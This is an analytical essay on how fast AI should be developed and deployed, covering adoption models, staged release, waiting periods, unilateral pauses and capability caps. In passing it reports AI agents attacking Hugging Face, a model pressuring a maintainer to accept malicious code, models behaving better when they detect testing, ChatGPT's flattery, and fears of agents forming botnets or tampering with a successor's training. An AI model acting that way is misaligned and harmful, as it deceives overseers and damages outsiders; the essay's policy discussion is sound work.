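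Van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that consent is harder to obtain for a technology than for a medical trial. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect. Even if developers could ask them all, any one person could veto something that would benefit millions. People also can't give informed consent to unknown risks. One proposed remedy is for a representative group to consent on everyone's behalf, but van de Poel doubts that a majority decision by such a group would still be informed consent.

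He favours introducing technologies gradually and watching their effects, rather than waiting, because people can still change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. He supports such an experiment only if it meets the broader principles behind medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and sharing risks and benefits justly.

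A person who uses a chatbot can at least read the terms and stop using it. Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and neither did the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code. In both cases, the developer or tester learned something valuable while an outsider bore the risk, and better consent forms for users would not have helped that outsider.

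### When time brings the information

Economists have tried to work out how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their models usually assume a planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses. This leaves out consent, because the planner can outweigh one person's refusal with other people's gains. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar complaint about the post's comparison with risky surgery, which ignores the patient's own preferences. Still, the models are useful for seeing what the best pace of adoption depends on.

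Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be disaster-prone. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back. Their example of a use that is hard to reverse is chatbots in secondary schools, which might continue even after it became clear that students were learning less.

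A simplified version of their rule, in which the new technology suits every sector equally well, needs these symbols:

- *μ* is the probability, given what people know so far, that the technology is disaster-prone.
- *λ* is the hazard, the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is disaster-prone.
- *η* is the probability that a sector using the technology can't switch back after a disaster.
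- *R* is what the new technology produces, as a multiple of what the old one produces.
- *k* is the yearly harm in a sector after a disaster, as a multiple of what the new technology produces there. Here *k* is at least 1, so the harm is at least as large as the benefit.
- *ρ* is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future.
- *g* and *G* are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies, both smaller than *ρ*.

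A sector should switch when

*R* − 1 > *μλη* × [1/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*k* − 1)*R*/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The sector would then permanently lose the amount in brackets, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the harm exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* or *ρ* − *G* turns a growing yearly amount into its total value today.

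Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which shrinks the right side, while the new technology's progress raises the gain on the left. Sectors with the least potential harm switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that the technology is disaster-prone, a hazard of 0.05 a year, and a 50% chance of being stuck. They set the discount rate at 4%, growth at 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new, and harms at one to five times output. Under these assumptions, no sector should switch for the first 18 years. About 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30, and more than three-quarters after 40.

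The long initial wait depends on assuming that the two technologies start out equally productive. If the new one were 30% better from the start, the least vulnerable sectors should adopt it at once. Acemoglu and Lensman present their numbers as a simple example, and the shape of the path is more informative than the dates.

Their most surprising result is that when the potential harm is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. If its growth rate is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if society can't stop using it. Fast growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short early delay gives up relatively little of it.

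Private companies would move faster than this because they bear only part of the harm. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider letting low-harm sectors choose freely while keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until it has a better record. This adds a way to stage a release by field of use. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 when it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

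### What two quiet years prove

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, no news is good news. If *μ*₀ is the probability at the start and *t* is the number of years without a disaster, the probability becomes

*μ* = *μ*₀ exp(−*λt*) / [*μ*₀ exp(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀],

where exp(−*λt*) is the chance that a disaster-prone technology stays quiet for *t* years.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is disaster-prone, with a hazard of 0.5 a year if it is. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 are disaster-prone and 900 are safe. Each disaster-prone one has a 37% chance (exp(−0.5 × 2)) of going two years without a disaster, so about 37 of the disaster-prone ones and all 900 safe ones will have clean records by then. The probability that a technology with a clean record is disaster-prone has therefore fallen from 10% to 37/937, or about 3.9%.

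This calculation goes wrong if the hazard rises with capability. Suppose a disaster-prone technology's hazard is only 0.01 a year at today's level but would rise to 0.5 at a level developers plan to reach later. About 98 of the 100 dangerous technologies would then get through two years without a disaster, and the probability that the technology is disaster-prone would fall only to 9.8%. A developer who used the higher hazard in the calculation would believe that this probability had fallen by more than half when it had hardly changed.

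The difference could be much larger for AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan used forecasters' judgements to model the last stretch of AI development. In the main scenario, the final AI is more than 200 times as hazardous as the first, before any protection from safety research. If a disaster-prone technology's hazard rose that steeply, a year without a disaster with the first system would be weaker evidence of safety than two days without one with the last. The scenario's numbers are guesses, but any steep rise makes early experience weaker evidence than the same amount of later experience.

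Like the rule of three, the calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the disaster.

### When use brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They thought this reasonable because people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but noted that early adoption might also help people learn. Gans (2024) built a two-period model around this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

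Let *x* be the share of possible uses in which society adopts AI in the first period, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner starts with a probability *μ* that AI is harmful, and values the second period at a fraction *β* of the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals *x*, so society can learn only by using AI, and full adoption would show for certain whether it is harmful.

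If society can withdraw AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* in the first period. In the second, it is worth *b* with probability 1 − *μ*, because the planner continues only if AI has proved harmless. The total is

*b* − *μd* + *β*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

which is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *β*)*b*/(*d* + *βb*). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but this is what its own payoff formula gives.)

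For example, let *b* be 1, *d* be 3, *β* be 0.9 and *μ* be 35%. The planner expects to lose 0.05 in the first period (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05). But there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless and earns 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.585 today (0.65 × 0.9 × 1). Adopting AI everywhere is therefore worth about 0.54 in total. The chance to learn raises the highest *μ* at which the planner would adopt AI from 33% to 49%.

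If adoption is permanent, the same full trial has an expected loss of 0.095, because discovering the harm no longer helps anyone avoid it. The planner does best by adopting AI in about 46% of uses, which is worth about 0.09. This level of adoption gives a fair chance of discovering harm while limiting the harm society is stuck with.

The table compares first-period adoption in Gans's general results with adoption by a planner who can't learn. AI "looks beneficial" if, at the start, its expected benefit exceeds its expected damage.

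| Where the information comes from | Society can withdraw AI | Society cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks beneficial; faster if it looks somewhat harmful |
| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks beneficial; no change if it looks harmful |

Gans had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compared with those of earlier information technology. In the reversible case, the first period may go badly, but there is always a second. A catastrophe would prevent a second period, and nothing learned from it could make up for the harm.

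His assumption about learning also makes wide release look more useful than it often is. If a fault appears in one session in 10,000, it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service with ten million daily sessions. Releasing to 1% of users would still produce about ten cases a day, which is probably enough to find it. Releasing to the other 99% would mostly produce more cases of the same fault, unless the fault were very rare or depended on unusual users or on many people using the system at once. For ordinary faults, a developer can learn most of what a wide release would show from a small one, while exposing far fewer people.

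*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company irreversibly expands a technology that is either good or bad for society. The company learns at least as much as the regulator does, but it may care less about the harm or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may have expanded by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

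The company is free to expand more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that society never loses on average when it does, because a company that is more eager than society to expand would hold back only if it saw value in waiting for more information. The proof supports gates that respond to evidence, but the regulator would still have to decide how high to set the cap from its own beliefs about the technology.

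### Raising the dose

An opinion piece in The Hill imagines a drug company defending itself as AI companies do, by saying that it believes in "gradual iterative deployment" and wants people to start taking its drugs now. The piece argues that nobody would take this seriously, because drug companies must make a case that their drugs are safe and effective before general sale. But drug developers also learn from human use. In the first human trials, doctors test a drug on volunteers and raise the dose in steps, following a rule they set in advance.

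In a simple version, three patients receive a low dose. If none suffers serious harm, three more receive the next dose up. If anyone suffers serious harm, the doctors stop raising the dose.

Three patients is a small sample. If a dose seriously harms 30% of patients, the chance that all three escape harm is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the rule would approve that dose about a third of the time. Having several gates helps. Suppose that four successive doses harm 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% of patients. The trial has about a 21% chance of reaching the fourth dose (0.857 × 0.729 × 0.343) and less than a 3% chance of passing all four.

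AI developers could set a rule before each stage begins, writing down how many sessions they will observe and of what kind, how long they will watch, which behaviour will stop the expansion, and how many users or permissions they will add if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI had no such rule for doubts about ChatGPT's tone in April 2025. Developers can also observe much larger samples than doctors can. A fault that appears in 1% of independent sessions has about a 0.004% chance of not appearing in any of 1,000 such sessions.

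The comparison between staged release and drug trials works best for access and permissions. A company can choose to have 1,000 users or 10,000, much as a doctor chooses a dose, but it can't choose a model's capability so precisely. The next model is also a different system, whereas the next dose is more of the same drug. Unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

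The more serious problem is that more people could be hurt. Van de Poel notes that the risks of a clinical trial usually fall on individuals and that doctors know more about them, while a technology can put everyone at risk in ways nobody has foreseen. Under the dose rule, doctors often stop only after a patient has been harmed. They accept this because the patient agreed to the risk and the harm is limited to that patient. For an AI that could cause a catastrophe, the rule would need an earlier signal, such as a failed attempt or a plan that a monitor caught.

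### When is a model worth studying?

Waiting is most useful when researchers have something informative to study in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that this had only recently become true. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or engage in significant deception, cheating or hacking. Using them to solve alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

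The faults that developers found in 2025 and 2026 support the second half of this claim. Nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents organise an attack when models could barely complete a task alone. The first half is too strong. The 2023 open letter proposed using the time to develop shared safety protocols and have independent experts audit them. Companies could have worked on security, auditing and law without a deceptive model to study. Amodei was also defending a period in which his own company kept building models.

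If he is right about current models, there may be a range of capability in which a system is strong enough for researchers to learn about a fault from it, but too weak for the fault to cause irreparable harm. Models appear to have reached this range for some faults, such as clumsy deception.

The period in which developers can safely learn from use may be short. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, by some time between March and September 2027, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet of hijacked computers and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could probably recover from such an attack, but it would be a terrible way to learn how to make AI safer.

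A developer can limit a model's permissions to somewhat widen the range in which faults can be observed safely. But if a fault appears only when an AI has a real chance to seize power, there may be no such range.

If stronger models are more informative, that may be a reason to delay a pause until they are stronger still. Gan tested this idea in a scenario where, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% without a pause and 15% with a 12-month pause at the start, during which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research.

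Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive over time and early findings also go out of date. In Gan's example, safety research is three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by then. The best time to start the pause is after about nine months, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. A later pause makes better use of stronger models, but it leaves the earlier months unprotected, and the model that researchers are studying is more dangerous by then.

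These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Amodei claims that research has become more productive. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but "not a number a regulator can rely on".

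## Can one developer hold back while others go on?

Pausing hurts a company immediately. Its customers wait longer for a better product, its researchers work with a weaker assistant, and its rivals may overtake it. Any benefits come later and go mostly to other people. If a rival overtakes it, the company's caution protects fewer people, because more of the danger then comes from the rival's model. Bieger and colleagues wrote their stopping rule for one group of keepers with one young AI, whereas a company in a race can stop its own model but not its rivals' models.

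How much a company risks by waiting depends on its lead. A company three months ahead can wait two months and still be in front, but if it waits six, it ends up three months behind and a rival decides how carefully the leading models are built and tested. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause. By the end of November it was holding back training, releases and some internal use anyway, without any agreement that its rivals would do the same.

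### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a public statement on the pace of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on exports to China.

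These steps are in order of difficulty. A company can take the first alone, as Anthropic did, but the others need governments. By November, the White House had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his second essay, but because a hotline does not slow anybody down, he also outlined a law. Two of its five principles concern speed, in different ways.

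One proposal would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The other would limit the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to follow what was happening. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should do it.

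To separate the two, he proposed a *waiting period*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

### What Anthropic did in November

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced several measures Anthropic was taking itself. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the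 delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a way to let safety and security catch up with development. The company delayed full internal use of one model and moved more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) attributes the staff figure to TechCrunch. Smaller-scale research continued.

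Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. During that time, it will not use such a model for research on making later models more capable. The wording allows staff to use the model for other work, including safety research.

Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that only the waiting period is called an experiment. Anthropic has committed to trying it, but not to keeping it. The delays and the release pause are already in force, but they apply to particular models or last until Anthropic judges that its safeguards are good enough. They don't oblige the company to delay the model after next. Amodei called the measures first steps that he hoped to formalise over time.

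Some readers doubted that the training delay was much of a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly would be egregious, and that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose it. METR's embedded evaluators are well placed to check, since they can ask what Anthropic had planned to run in November.

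Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the rise alongside mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community. One day's trading can't establish why investors bought, and they might respond very differently to a year-long halt. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market makes any restraint impossible.

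### Whether restraint spreads

Amodei has long argued that one company's good practices can lead others to adopt them, an effect he calls the Race to the Top. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

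Rivals followed Anthropic's first safety policy and its offer to embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that one developer's example can influence others. But OpenAI's arrangement with evaluators is narrower than Anthropic's, and both practices are easy to adopt compared with giving up a lead. A company can admit six evaluators without falling behind, whereas a rival that copied a long pause would lose revenue and time, and would gain customers if it kept going instead.

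Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, it speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices make up for the race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

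### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

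| Measure | What it delays | By how much | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Fully automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Fully automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
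| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A wait delays research so little because the company carries on with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose research runs at *s* times its unaided pace with the new model and at *r* times with the previous one. During a wait of *W* days, the company makes *rW* days' worth of unaided progress instead of *sW*. It can make up the difference in *W*(1 − *r*/*s*) days once the wait is over. If the new model doubles the pace and the previous one multiplies it by 1.8, a 14-day wait delays research by only 1.4 days.

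The wait sets the company back further when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one. If the new model speeds up research tenfold and the old one only fivefold, the same wait sets the company back seven days. The company also loses time again with every new model. This is why the forecast delays are longer for the later milestones. It also fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod", because the wait slows a company only slightly while AI is a modest help, and more when each model greatly improves on the last.

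In this simple calculation, the wait for each model delays progress by at most the length of that wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates an upper limit of 84 days in total. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each wait. He calls both assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

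The six-week training delay slows progress even less because it applies only once and doesn't stop other research. Researchers can spend those weeks improving their methods, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

All these figures depend on generous assumptions about how companies apply the rules. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, though Anthropic has promised only an experiment. His estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These estimates are also medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results don't confirm them independently, because a mistake in the shared model would affect both.

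*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is now contributing less than METR thinks, a rule against using the newest model should delay a developer even less at first.

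The largest assumption is that the wait applies to whichever developer is in the lead. If only Anthropic waits and a rival is two weeks behind, the rival may reach the milestone on nearly the original date. The delay would then affect which company gets there first more than how long the rest of the world has to prepare.

In September, Amodei wanted pacing to gain an extra year or two. The 126 days gained from a 60-day wait are about a third of a year. Anthropic's own measures gain much less time than that, which also makes them easier to adopt alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may be substantial for a product launch, but if it sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic gives up little of its technical lead.

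### What a company can learn while it waits

The number of days gained is a poor measure of a pause's value. More than 100 people working for six weeks do over 11 years of work. If they secure the computers that will hold the next model's weights, or find out why the current model misbehaves, they can reduce the danger without changing the date of any milestone. A company could also wait 90 days and learn almost nothing.

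A 14-day wait is long enough to find some faults. If staff ran 5,000 varied sessions a day with the new model and none of the 70,000 failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.004%. Two weeks would have been ample time to find ChatGPT's flattery but, without better monitoring, probably too little to find the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would make the wait into a stage for observation. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period was over. The fingerprint prevents it from testing one version and using another. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to appear, such as those that arise in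 large groups of agents or over long tasks.

The developer could meanwhile keep training the model. Blocking training as well would slow progress more, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. If a harmful model was already causing damage, the auditor could allow early use of a new model to respond to it.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. The public would then do much of the observing. He fears that companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models, because release takes work on classifiers, legal questions and arrangements with cloud providers, which distracts them from the race. As progress speeds up, the same delay between internal and public use also leaves public models further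 behind internal ones in capability.

Anthropic's November measures could widen this gap. The company may hold a model back from the public for months but use it for capabilities research after 14 days. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its monitoring enough for a public release has this backwards. Building the next AI is more dangerous than anything an ordinary customer does with the model, and weak monitors might miss a group of agents tampering with its successor's training.

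He goes too far in treating every problem with public release as a problem with internal use too. A filter may be too weak to stop a determined criminal from making a biological weapon, but that matters less inside the company, because the engineers building the next model are not trying to make one. His argument is much stronger when the company is worried about the model's own behaviour. But his rule would expose the public to faults before researchers had understood them, so the company would still need to test the model privately first.

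### The dispute over pausing alone

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company should stop even if nobody follows. They called the plan SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as the view that employees who believe their company is building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their concerns to journalists and governments. Others apply the idea to whole companies.

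The writer Scott Alexander opposed it in *Against SURA*, but he did not oppose pauses in general. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his order of preference. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves. He also wants to keep open an option called Plan C. In Buterin's summary of it, the careful companies extend their lead as far as they can, then stop when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release that system at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

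Buterin objects that every company can adopt the same plan, because each believes it is the careful one. He draws on earlier essays in which Alexander praised methods that favour whoever is right, such as open debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. On this view, racing also works equally well for anyone. If all the companies follow Plan C, they all speed up, and none gains a lead it can use.

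The plan also depends on a lead large enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Amodei's figures are higher, but even a few months would be a short time for research that has already taken years. A company might also use its lead too early or too late, because nobody can say exactly when AI is about to become dangerous.

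Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a pause. In the version Irving prefers, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but resumes if other companies don't follow. The company moves researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and tighten the terms as others join.

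A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let *q* be the chance that things go well if the careful company keeps racing, *f* the chance if it stops for good and nobody follows, and *m* the chance if everyone pauses. If others follow with probability *x*, stopping is better when

*xm* + (1 − *x*)*f* > *q*, or *x* > (*q* − *f*)/(*m* − *f*).

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested about 80% for *q* and 60% for *f* to explain why a reasonable person at Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose a mutual pause would raise the chance to 95%. The company should then stop only if the probability that others will follow is above 57%, and few people would put it that high.

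The result is different if the pause is temporary. Suppose no one follows and the company resumes after a few months, having lost only a little ground, so the chance of things going well is 78% instead of 60%. The pause is then worthwhile as long as the chance that others will follow is above 12%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Irving and Alexander can agree about the danger of falling far behind and still disagree about pausing.

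The values of *q* and *f* are also in dispute. If the careful company is only slightly safer than its rivals, with *q* at 65%, even a permanent stop needs only a 14% chance that others will follow. A company's leaders are poor judges of this difference because they have strong reasons to see their own company as safer.

Häggström rejects this kind of bargaining. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

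His principle is persuasive about responsibility, since a rival's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. Whether a company also makes the world safer by stopping depends on what other companies do next. They might hire its staff and take over its customers. On the other hand, a leading company that gave up its business would give governments a believable warning, because it would lose so much by stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides with those who want to stop. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an excellent reason to continue, but he notes that his position differs less from Alexander's in practice than it seems to, because both support a global pause.

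### Pacing at home or a deal abroad

Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

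The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about how much time those choices need. It does not expect companies to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping on the research. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not slow down that long on their own without losing their lead.

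The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. An early pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the US government would try to slow China down.

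This is a conditional pause like Irving's, on a national scale, and it has the same difficulty. Somebody has to decide when the talks have failed, while companies with idle computers press for an answer. The case for stopping early is that a country has more to offer in negotiations while it still has a lead. Amodei's approach avoids that gamble, but it works only if his optimism about alignment is right. Waits totaling four months would not be enough if the work takes five years.

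To slow domestic companies, the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power they may use for AI research. It considers this more promising than blocking particular models whose safety has not kept up, for reasons much like Westover's doubts about safety cases. A cap would limit new experiments as well as use of the newest model, so a company could not simply carry on with the previous model. The group also supports waiting periods, preferably much longer than 90 days. annawang notes that the group has discussed allowing companies to do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. The group values even Anthropic's short experiment as practice, because companies will have to learn which uses count as capabilities research and whether their staff follow the rule.

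### A limit that companies share

A shared limit would remove much of the penalty for waiting. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

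This would replace each company's own gate with a shared one. No company would fall behind by stopping there, as long as all its serious rivals stopped too. The leader would still give up some of its lead, because the others could catch up while it waited. The companies would then start the next stage almost level, which might make that stage more competitive than the last.

Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on those three words would be 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. In general, perplexity is exp(*L*), where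 *L* is the average of −ln(*p*) and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct word. *L* is the pre-training loss that OpenAI published in November, so perplexity expresses the same information on a different scale.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it with little compute during training, well before knowing which practical skills the model will have. It also changes more smoothly than scores on many tests, and a model cannot easily fake a better score. Models with better pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a limit on perplexity might help keep that reasoning visible for longer.

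Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models may predict text equally well even though one has had far more reinforcement learning and is much better at long tasks. He also thought the measure was easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

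A perplexity limit could be harmful as well as weak, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face. A perplexity limit would therefore need to be combined with another measure, such as a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning or a set of tests on long tasks.

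How easily companies can game the score depends partly on which text is used. OpenAI's figures came from its own code, which its rivals can't see. If the companies agreed on a public text instead, they could train on it to get a better score without making their models more capable, or keep similar text out of training to get a worse one. Under a limit, companies would be more tempted to seek a worse score, because a model that looks less capable may be developed further. An independent evaluator could keep a secret collection of new text and run each company's model on it. The evaluator would need access to the unreleased model, including any version that the company would rather not submit.
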